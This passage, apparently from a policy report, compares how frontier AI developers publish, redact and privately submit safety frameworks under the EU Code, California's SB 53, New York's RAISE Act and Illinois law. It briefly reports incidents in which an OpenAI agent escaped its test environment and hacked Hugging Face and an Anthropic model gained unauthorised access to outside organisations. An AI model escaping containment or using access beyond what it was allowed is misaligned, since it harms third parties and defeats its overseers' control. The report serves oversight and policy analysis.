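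Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a further request and fine the company only if it fails to answer that one.

Two incidents from the summer soon made the questions more pointed. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

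According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the most direct public evidence of what the AI Office thinks of the material it receives. The report does not identify the documents, so it is not evidence that either company's framework was inadequate.

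The Commission later confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any case had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices as a result. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission has not published the answers, but those about changed practices could show whether a company had revised its framework or changed only its internal procedures.

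The AI Office may not be able to act on everything it learns. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Code, however, covers a model's whole life, including development before release. A signatory's framework may therefore promise safeguards for internal tests, and if these lawyers are right, officials can read about those safeguards but cannot enforce them.

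### Guidance on writing the documents

The Commission has begun to explain parts of the Code. In October 2026 it published a report, with a detailed checklist, on who is responsible for managing risk, a subject that every framework must cover. A company that has copied the Code's wording on responsibilities without naming a committee or an executive should now find it harder to claim it is unsure what the Code requires. Signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office in a taskforce, which took up the safety chapter in July 2026 (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

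There appears to be no official template for the public summaries, or guidance on when they are necessary. A template would help readers compare companies, but would not guarantee useful summaries. The Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which has an official form, but Euractiv reports that many developers have disclosed very little or nothing, and that the Commission contacted those that had not published the form.

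## California, New York and Illinois: a published framework with redactions

Under California's SB 53 and very similar laws in New York and Illinois, the public and the regulator get nearly the same document. State officials start with the published framework, including any redactions, whereas the AI Office can read the full version of a signatory's framework.

### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

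The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In it, the developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
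- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
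- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The list overlaps heavily with Measure 1.1 of the EU Code, though SB 53 does not require developers to forecast when a model will pass the next threshold. The larger difference is that a Californian developer must publish the framework itself, whereas a signatory of the Code may publish only a shorter account of it.

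A developer can, however, write a ten-page framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law leaves the standards and methods to the company but requires it to follow whatever it lays out. Detail is therefore risky for the developer, because a promise to test a model every time its effective compute doubles is easier to catch it breaking than a promise to test "regularly." The legislature's findings call for "standardized" reporting, but SB 53 sets no format, so two compliant frameworks can be very hard to compare.

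### The redaction clause

The redaction rules in section 22757.12(f) apply to every document a developer publishes under that section, including transparency reports and the justification it must give for a material change to its framework. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they can redact their transparency reports on the same grounds.

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the five interests described earlier, such as a trade secret or public safety. SB 53 does not define "necessary", and the developer makes the first judgment without needing permission. The EU Code applies the word to publication instead, so a signatory publishes a summary only as far as publication is necessary. When nobody can show that a sentence needs to be public or that it needs to be secret, a Californian developer has to publish it, but a signatory to the Code may leave it out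 of its summary.

Under SB 53, a developer may make any redaction necessary to protect a trade secret, however useful the missing passage would be to outside experts. At Seoul, by contrast, companies promised to weigh the secrecy of commercial information against the public's interest in the text.

The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Suppose it removes the rules a filter uses to recognise questions about biological weapons. It could write that it has removed two sentences on what the filter looks for, because a user who read them could phrase a question to get past it. A note reading only "redacted for public safety" would give the reason but not the kind of information removed. To justify that omission, the developer would have to argue that even naming the kind of information was dangerous. This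 argument might work for a classified weapons test, but it would be hard to make for most of the ten matters.

A company might also change a redacted passage. The duty to publish and justify material changes has no exception for redacted text, so readers could learn that the company had altered a commitment they were never able to read. The company could also redact parts of the justification.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the clause does not specify when that period begins. If it begins at publication, a developer could lawfully delete in January 2031 the information it redacted in January 2026, even if it still sold a model it had tested under that framework. The vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by tying retention to the life of the model.

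A developer that redacts too much has failed to publish a compliant document and can be fined under SB 53. The fine depends on severity and is capped at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The law itself does not provide for a court order requiring the developer to publish the missing text.

### What California's officials receive in confidence

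The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential document from developers, and neither is the framework.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but sets no minimum content for it. The summary is due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

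The second is the incident report, which covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could complete the report without quoting its framework.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. The provision does not mention internal-use risk summaries, so the attorney general, who enforces the law, might not routinely see the documents most likely to show that a company is neglecting its own rules on internal use. The attorney general's staff arguably have a "need to know", but it is strange that the legislature left the point open.

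The legislature exempted both kinds of document, along with whistleblowers' reports, from the California Public Records Act because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents and the attorney general will publish one on whistleblowers, both using anonymised and aggregated information. Because so few companies develop frontier models, officials may have to keep these annual reports very general to protect anonymity.

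### How the attorney general could obtain the full version

SB 53 does not expressly give the attorney general a right to see an unredacted framework. The office would have to use its ordinary powers, which the Act leaves intact. It could ask the company for the text, subpoena it as part of an investigation, or sue and demand it during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The company's duty to retain redacted information is useful mainly because it ensures that the text still exists if the office seeks it.

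An employee might also bring the text to the attorney general. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are likely to have read the full version. They may take information to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent them. Since an unnecessary redaction breaks the Act, an employee who reasonably thought the company had redacted a passage as a trade secret only because it was embarrassing should be protected.

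These routes all depend on somebody becoming suspicious first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this criticism of the whole law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough."

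*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, is more positive. It describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. This description is too generous for the redacted parts of a framework, because officials can investigate a redaction but SB 53 does not require anyone to read the redacted text.

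SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act does not cover unredacted frameworks, so an attorney general who obtained one would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for investigation files, to keep it confidential.

### Whether hidden commitments are binding

A developer can be fined for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Suppose the full version of a developer's framework says it will not release a model that scores above 40% on a certain biology test, and the public version redacts the number. If the developer releases a model that scores 55%, it has probably broken the law, though no outside reader could have known.

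The statute's structure supports this reading. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of documented protocols, which the developer must write, follow and publish. The redaction clause lets the developer remove material from the documents it publishes, so the natural reading is that a redaction changes what the public sees without changing the framework. The duty to keep the hidden text would make little sense if nobody could enforce that text, and courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

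A company could reply that "framework" means the published document, because publication is part of the same duty, and that the public cannot rely on promises it has never seen. This argument is weaker because it would let a company escape a legal obligation by redacting it, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. A company that knowingly broke a redacted part of its framework while publicly claiming to have followed the framework could also be liable for making a misleading statement about compliance.

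It is less clear whether SB 53 covers instructions that the company never put in its framework. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing catastrophic risk, which arguably includes a staff manual that tells engineers how to run the biology test. If so, the company should have published the manual, with redactions where necessary. But the Act also requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten matters, which suggests a general document, and a court might be reluctant to make companies publish every manual. If the manual doesn't count, the company could move the 40% limit into it and avoid both having to explain a redaction and risking a fine for exceeding the limit.

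### How New York gave up its right to the full version

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have given state officials more access to developers' safety protocols. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, introduced in March 2025, would have required a developer to publish its protocol with "appropriate redactions" and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general, who could have seen the unredacted version on request.

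The New York State Legislature's next draft defined the redactions it would allow. It also let the state's homeland security division or the attorney general see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. A company could have withheld classified material from the state, but not trade secrets. The EU Code has a similar rule for Model Reports.

The third version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), removed the annual audit but kept the officials' right of access. This version became law. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 dates the governor's approval memo to 19 December 2025.

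The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed this right. That amendment, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S 8828, replaced the whole article. The new article repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word and does not entitle the attorney general or anyone else in the state government to see the full version on request.

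| | As introduced, March 2025 | As signed, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | A redacted copy | A redacted copy | A redacted copy that describes and justifies the redactions |
| State access to the full version | Attorney general, on request | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request, except for redactions that federal law requires | No express right, but a new office may consider requiring developers to send their frameworks |
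| What the developer must keep | The unredacted protocol, for as long as the model is in use plus five years | The same | The unredacted information, for five years |
| Records of tests | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | The same | No such duty |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |

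The earlier versions also prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in their documents. The amended Act prohibits only such statements, and excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The change matters for a document with gaps because, under the old wording, the state could have argued that a company had misled readers by leaving out a fact that changed the meaning of the rest.

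The amendment helped outside readers by requiring developers to explain their redactions, which earlier versions did not do. It also gave the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. But it left the attorney general worse off, with no right to read a company's actual rules and no new right to other documents. The new office must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but it does not have to send them.

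S 8828 drops the right of access without explanation. Most likely, New York wanted its law to match California's, and the right disappeared along with most of the original text. The amendment copies SB 53's findings, including a reference to advances in wildfire forecasting. It also appears to contain a copying error. The exemption from New York's public-records law covers internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in SB 53 is correct. A court would probably disregard the mistake, though a journalist seeking one of the summaries might argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

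Uniform rules let a company write one framework for both states and save readers from comparing two sets of redactions. But New York could have kept its right of access without creating any inconsistency for the public, since the developer would only have had to send the state an existing document when asked.

### What New York's new office can add

Section 1429 of the amended Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. New York could therefore restore by regulation much of what it removed from the statute.

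The wording seems to allow the office to demand the full version. The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes under section 1421, so the five grounds for redaction would not automatically apply to a document sent privately to the office under a new rule. A developer might object that "may consider" is weaker than "may require". But the same section authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the Act, and there would be little point in considering a requirement that the office could never impose.

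The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure, but not frameworks that the office collects under its own rules. To keep those frameworks confidential, the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's public-records law, including the one for trade secrets. Companies would probably want to know how those exemptions would apply before handing over details of their security arrangements.

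The office could also use its power to improve the public version, for example by requiring a standard form for explaining redactions, so that readers could see how often each company relied on trade secrecy. Developers must already describe "in detail" how they handle the ten matters, and a rule could specify how much detail is enough.

None of this can happen under the Act before 1 January 2027, because S 8828 postpones the rulemaking section and the duties on developers until then. Officials can prepare rules and consult companies in the meantime, but they have no power under section 1429 to make a developer send or publish anything. After that date, large frontier developers must pay the office's costs, which will give it a steady source of money. Each developer must also name contacts to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies, though the Act does not expressly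 require those contacts to answer.

From 2028 the office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. If companies redact heavily in the first year, officials can say so in that report.

### Illinois's published audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework in the same words as California and New York, and requires large frontier developers to publish one. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents directly to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

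The main novelty in Illinois's law is an annual outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. It gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must report on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, assess its internal controls in detail, and recommend improvements.

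The developer then redacts the report on the same five grounds that California allows. It sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and publishes it online with a summary of the findings. As in California, it must describe and justify what it removes.

DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The private auditor that the developer hires must have access to all necessary materials, so it can read passages that the attorney general has no express right to see. New York's original bill would have let its attorney general read the unredacted audit on request, as would SB 1047, according to the legislative summary on LegiPlex. Illinois adopted the audit from these proposals but not the attorney general's access to it.

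The published report should still help outside readers, because it gives them the opinion of someone who has read the full version. If the section on frameworks includes the redaction rule, as California's does, the auditor may also have to say whether the redactions were necessary. That would be the first routine check on redactions in any of the three states. How useful it is will depend on how much of the auditor's criticism the developer then removes.

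Illinois also has a better retention rule, which requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

Law firms describe the Illinois law's starting dates differently. DLA Piper mentions a delay only for the audits and says the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini also lists the framework provisions among those delayed, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* refers to several obligations that begin in 2028. The duty to publish a framework may therefore start a year later in Illinois than in New York. This will make little difference if companies post the same document online for all three states.

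### Open questions and proposed changes

California has had a year with SB 53, but Ziosi and colleagues still list how detailed a framework should be among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. They argue that these early decisions will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One member of the group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office presumably has someone who has considered the question.

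Unlike New York with its new office, California has no agency with an express power to add disclosure duties by regulation. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only on whether compliance with a federal rule can replace incident reporting to the state. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not to the contents of a framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature dropped a proposed power for the attorney general to issue certain regulations, along with audits that would have begun in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. California can still publish advice, or take a company to court over a vague framework or an excessive redaction.

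The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach of all three states. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason to let companies write their own thresholds, but a much weaker one for keeping those thresholds from regulators, who could read a full framework without dictating its contents.

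California has already begun to increase its supply of outside checkers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that laws signed in September create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations.

A more ambitious bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December 2026. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, presents the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53. The office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, met the threshold for a mandatory report. This is because SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that breaks into another company's systems may do neither.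 Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

AB 1 would extend mandatory reporting to incidents of this kind and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. The evaluators would find it hard to do their job without reading the full framework, so the bill might indirectly give the state the access that SB 53 does not expressly provide. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention the redaction clause, so the bill might leave the public version unchanged.

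SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A company whose defence contract prohibited it from describing certain safeguards could therefore leave them out of the public version, even if none of the five grounds for redaction applied.

California could also lose incident reports, one of its two confidential channels, by approving a federal reporting rule without arranging to receive the reports. If the Office of Emergency Services accepts a federal rule as equivalent, a developer can follow that rule instead, even if it does not require a report to California. New York has a similar arrangement but requires the company to send the state's office a copy at the same time.

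In July 2026, DLA Piper described the state laws as an emerging national standard in the absence of a federal statute. It also noted that two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire federally licensed organisations to audit them. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned against simply adopting SB 53 as the federal standard because it lacks verification. Disclosure rules would matter as much as audits in any such law, because if Congress replaced the state laws without requiring publication, American developers could again decide for themselves how much of their frameworks to show the public.

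## How developers have divided their frameworks since the laws took effect

Most of the large American developers have signed the EU Code and also fall under SB 53, so they must give the AI Office a full framework and publish one. Because SB 53 allows redactions, a simple way to do both is to write one document, send it to the AI Office, and post it online with the sensitive passages blacked out.

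The current frameworks of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI contain no marked redactions. These companies seem to have written frameworks they were willing to publish in full and kept anything more sensitive in other documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear account of who decides.

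### A legal document beside a voluntary policy

Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and published it on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it would use the document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which it did not list. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be.

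This split makes sense for Anthropic because it can commit to an experimental test in its voluntary policy without risking a fine under SB 53 if the test turns out to be useless. But Anthropic can also weaken the voluntary policy more freely. It praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection may not extend to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of the policy, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse changes made in that version.

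If the two documents conflict, the compliance framework is probably the only enforceable one. A court might find that the Responsible Scaling Policy is enforceable too, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function rather than its title, and the policy also contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

OpenAI made a similar split. CIO Dive reported the release of OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. The two are not completely separate, because further detail on how OpenAI approves a release is in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework.

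OpenAI uses the new document for two legal purposes. In California, it is the company's framework under SB 53. In the EU, the same file is the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework. No other large developer appears to have published a text expressly as its summary for the EU Code.

The text's double role is a little awkward. If it is a summary, OpenAI must have a longer framework for the AI Office. If the longer one describes the company's tests for biological weapons in more detail, that detail would look very much like part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish.

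OpenAI could answer that SB 53 only requires it to describe its approach to ten matters, that 20 pages suffice for this, and that the longer text exists to satisfy European rules. This argument is convincing for material that only the Code requires, such as forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier, which the public text omits. It is less convincing for extra detail on the ten matters themselves. A company can plausibly say that a staff manual is not part of its framework, but this is harder to claim about a document the company calls a framework when dealing with EU officials. Only the AI Office can routinely compare the two texts, and it does not enforce SB 53.

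OpenAI also mentions two internal plans for responding to incidents, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the safety plan covers how to judge an incident's severity and which teams to notify, but the company does not list the severity levels or say how fast staff must act. A redaction would also show readers that more text exists, but OpenAI would then have to explain why they can't see it.

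### One document for several laws

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, is 15 pages long and names the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The laws define the models they cover differently, so Microsoft runs its first round of tests on any model that meets at least one of the definitions. Because the EU's computing threshold is lower, the process that California readers see described also covers smaller models than SB 53 does.

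The European list of risks has had a similar effect. After the Code and the two American laws were final, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, according to its change log. The company has no thresholds for either yet and says it is still researching them.

Microsoft does not mention a longer version of its framework. The 15 pages it has published may be the full text, in which case the AI Office knows no more about Microsoft's general policy than the public does. But the Code requires a forecast of when a model will reach the next risk level, and the 15 pages do not contain one. Either the AI Office has another text, or Microsoft has left out a required item, or it has not yet had a model that obliges it to submit a framework.

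xAI has kept one document and rewritten it for a different set of rules. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with that law. The company said it might redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It might also give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or "appropriate government agencies".

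That version had two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but an outsider with access to the model could have checked it.

xAI (2026) released a nine-page version on 30 June, written largely in the Code's vocabulary. It does not name SB 53 or mention redaction, and both numbers are gone. So are the names of the tests. The company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", yet it does not list any tiers. That sentence and the one before it appear word for word in OpenAI's framework, released a month earlier, where OpenAI goes on to describe tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

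Signatories of the Code must define risk tiers, so xAI may have put its tiers in a full version for the AI Office. Or it may have adopted the sentence without having any tiers. The new text has no gaps or notes where the numbers used to be, and no change log. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, but xAI could have posted one separately.

The company also says it will maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it means to stop. The framework lists broad categories of attackers, such as insiders and state-sponsored groups, but does not include the goal itself.

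### Frameworks that do not present themselves as legal documents

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April and runs to 20 pages. Google presents it as a set of company protocols. The overview names no law, and comes closest in a footnote that links to Anthropic's SB 53 announcement. Even so, Google seems to have had the Code in mind. It promises an early review if it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been materially undermined". METR's template, which follows the Code, has a very similar test.

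Google's governance section is three sentences long. Google says it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities but does not name a committee or an executive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the section thin. Google has signed the Code, which requires a framework to specify who is responsible for what, so the AI Office probably has a more detailed text. This evidence is indirect, and Google may have given officials the same three sentences.

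Google DeepMind describes one confidential channel. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments, subject to concerns about proprietary and sensitive material. This could include test results and plans for reducing the risk. Its framework's disclosure section does not mention the routine copy that signatories must give the AI Office.

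Meta, which has not signed the Code, released version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it significantly more rigorous than the original. The framework's chapters on scope and governance make promises that closely resemble duties in SB 53, though they name no law. Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each major release, redact trade secrets or other material "as appropriate under law", and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It also promises to send the authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

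Meta applies this redaction rule to reports on individual models. It is also more specific than Google about who makes decisions. Either its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model for deployment, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards.

Amazon's framework dates from early 2025 and cites the Seoul commitments as its basis. Its main text is five pages long, and there appears to be no later version. Amazon promised to revisit the document at least once a year. The lack of a newer version does not prove that Amazon broke this promise, because it could have reviewed the document without making a material change.

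Amazon adds an unusually detailed appendix on security. Employees must prove their identity with a hardware token at least once a day, sensitive operations can require two people, and the company keeps data centre entry records for at least ten years. Amazon uses these controls to help sell its cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to describe them. The appendix shows that a company can publish a lot about its security without revealing which system to attack.

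Mistral, a French developer, has signed the Code, but it is not among the twelve developers with published frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in December 2025. It may have a regulator-only framework, which the Code allows when publication is not necessary, or it may have had no model that required a framework.

| Developer | Public framework | Rules it names | Signs of a longer text |
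|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025), beside a voluntary policy | SB 53 and unnamed others | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), beside a voluntary policy | SB 53 and the EU Code | Strong: OpenAI describes it as a summary of its EU framework |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | EU AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | None, apart from the missing forecasts |
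| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | EU Code; SB 53 only in the December 2025 version | Some: it refers to risk tiers and a Security Goal that it does not set out |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | None as its stated basis | Indirect: very little on who is responsible |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | None in the chapters on scope and governance | None in those chapters |
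| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (early 2025) | Seoul commitments only | None |
| Mistral | None on METR's December 2025 list | | Too little evidence to tell |

OpenAI comes closest to having a public text with confidential annexes, because it identifies both the longer framework and the internal plans. For most other developers, the main reason to think a longer text exists is that the Code requires things the public document lacks.

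The shortage of marked redactions is consistent with companies writing more vaguely to avoid having to explain redactions. But the first frameworks were already vague in places in 2023, before companies had to explain redactions, so the law can't be the only cause of the vagueness. xAI's two versions allow a comparison from before and after SB 53 took effect. The numbers disappeared six months after that date, when the company rewrote the document in European terms.

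### Why one public version is public everywhere

Anyone in the world can read a framework that a developer posts for California, which limits what the developer can gain by preparing separate versions. A shorter EU summary may be easier to read, but it can't keep secret anything the Californian text reveals. OpenAI's decision to use one file for both is therefore sensible, and also avoids the risk that two public documents will contradict each other.

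The law that requires the most publication effectively sets the minimum for the others. If New York's new office decided that describing a threshold "in detail" meant publishing its numbers, a company could hardly keep claiming that it needed to redact the same numbers in California.

A redaction fails if the hidden information appears in another document. If a company hid one of the two numbers in METR's cyber threshold in its California document and the other in its New York document, a reader with both would have the whole threshold. Similarly, a developer gains nothing by redacting a pass mark in its framework if it then prints the mark beside the score in a system card. Old versions can also reveal what a developer has since removed. xAI's December limits are still public, even though the company has removed them from its current text.

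A developer under both sets of rules can still keep two kinds of material for the AI Office alone. It can remove passages from the Californian text on one of the five grounds, with an explanation. It can also leave out material that the Code requires and SB 53 does not, such as forecasts or an analysis of risks to fundamental rights, without marking the omissions. A European developer too small for the American duty to publish a framework has much more freedom.

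### METR's example framework

METR's template addresses both the Code and SB 53 in one document. METR based its August 2025 draft mainly on the Code and added SB 53 in November. The later draft's table of contents has new entries for internal-use risk reports, which SB 53 requires, and for a changelog. Most of the main headings stayed the same, so a company that had already written a framework for the Code probably had little to add for California.

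The November draft also has a key that labels passages by their legal source. METR distinguishes text that comes from:

- the Code's specific list of what a framework must contain, or the AI Act itself
- the Code's broader requirement for a high-level description of how the developer assesses and reduces risk
- SB 53
- none of these, such as sample methods and best practices

These labels are useful when a law changes, because the company can see which sentences the change affects. They also show METR's interpretations. For example, METR reads the "high-level description" as covering how the developer will carry out five of the Code's other commitments, from identifying risks to securing models. A company that read the phrase more narrowly could send the AI Office a much shorter document and still call it complete.

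METR says the template may not fully comply with either set of rules. Some of the hard parts are still blank, including the reasons for running tests at particular points in a model's development. However, the November draft goes further than the Code on publication. The August summary committed to public summaries "as necessary", whereas the November one commits to them "to enable public accountability".

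A drafter can use the key to see why a passage is there but not who may read it, so a company that wants several versions needs another set of labels.

### Building the versions from one master text

No developer appears to have published its drafting method, but the laws and METR's template suggest a workable one. The drafter would start with a table that has a row for every legal requirement, including SB 53's ten matters and the items in Measure 1.1 of the Code. Overlapping requirements can share a row. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly matches each safety measure in the Code's third draft with excerpts from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it includes relevant text from at least five companies.

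A company can do the same with its own draft. An empty row means it has missed a requirement. A passage that fits no row is voluntary, and the company can either keep it in the legal framework, which makes it enforceable, or move it to a separate policy.

The drafter then marks who may read each part of the master text, starting with everything public. Anyone who wants to withhold something has to name the exact words, one of the five grounds in SB 53, and the harm that publication would cause. It is better to withhold individual words than whole paragraphs, because a paragraph about security may contain one sensitive number and several commitments that are safe to publish. It is also better to write the reason down immediately, because a lawyer who has to justify the redaction months later may otherwise have to guess what the security team was worried about.

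Passages that only the Code requires get a different label because the developer can omit them in California without citing any of the five grounds. The AI Office must receive the whole framework, however its passages are labelled.

To make the redacted version, the drafter replaces the labelled words with a visible gap and a note on what kind of information is missing and why. Someone who has not seen the master text should then try to work out the missing words from the rest of the document, the company's system cards and earlier versions of the framework. If they can do so easily, the redaction protects nothing and is hard to defend as necessary.

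The drafter should write the summary from the redacted version, because someone working from the master text might accidentally paraphrase a secret. A colleague with access to the master text should then check that the summary does not turn "we aim to" into "we will". If the redacted version is already short and readable, the company can use it as the summary, as OpenAI seems to have done with its Californian text.

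The public and regulator-only versions of a framework need the same version number and passage numbering. California gives developers longer to publish a change than the AI Office gives them to submit one, so officials and the public could have different texts for several weeks. Without shared numbering, it would be easy to lose track of which text a model was tested under.

The change log should show readers what changed. Microsoft says in its log that it adjusted how often it updates the framework "to align with regulatory obligations", but gives neither the old interval nor the new one. Google DeepMind's log is more helpful on security. In it, the company reports raising the recommended protection for several kinds of dangerous capability to a named level, which it says should stop non-state attackers and insiders.

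### One security clause in three versions

The clause in this table is an invented example. It applies to a fictional developer's most capable models, which the developer calls Tier 3.

| Version | Reader | Illustrative text |
|---|---|---|
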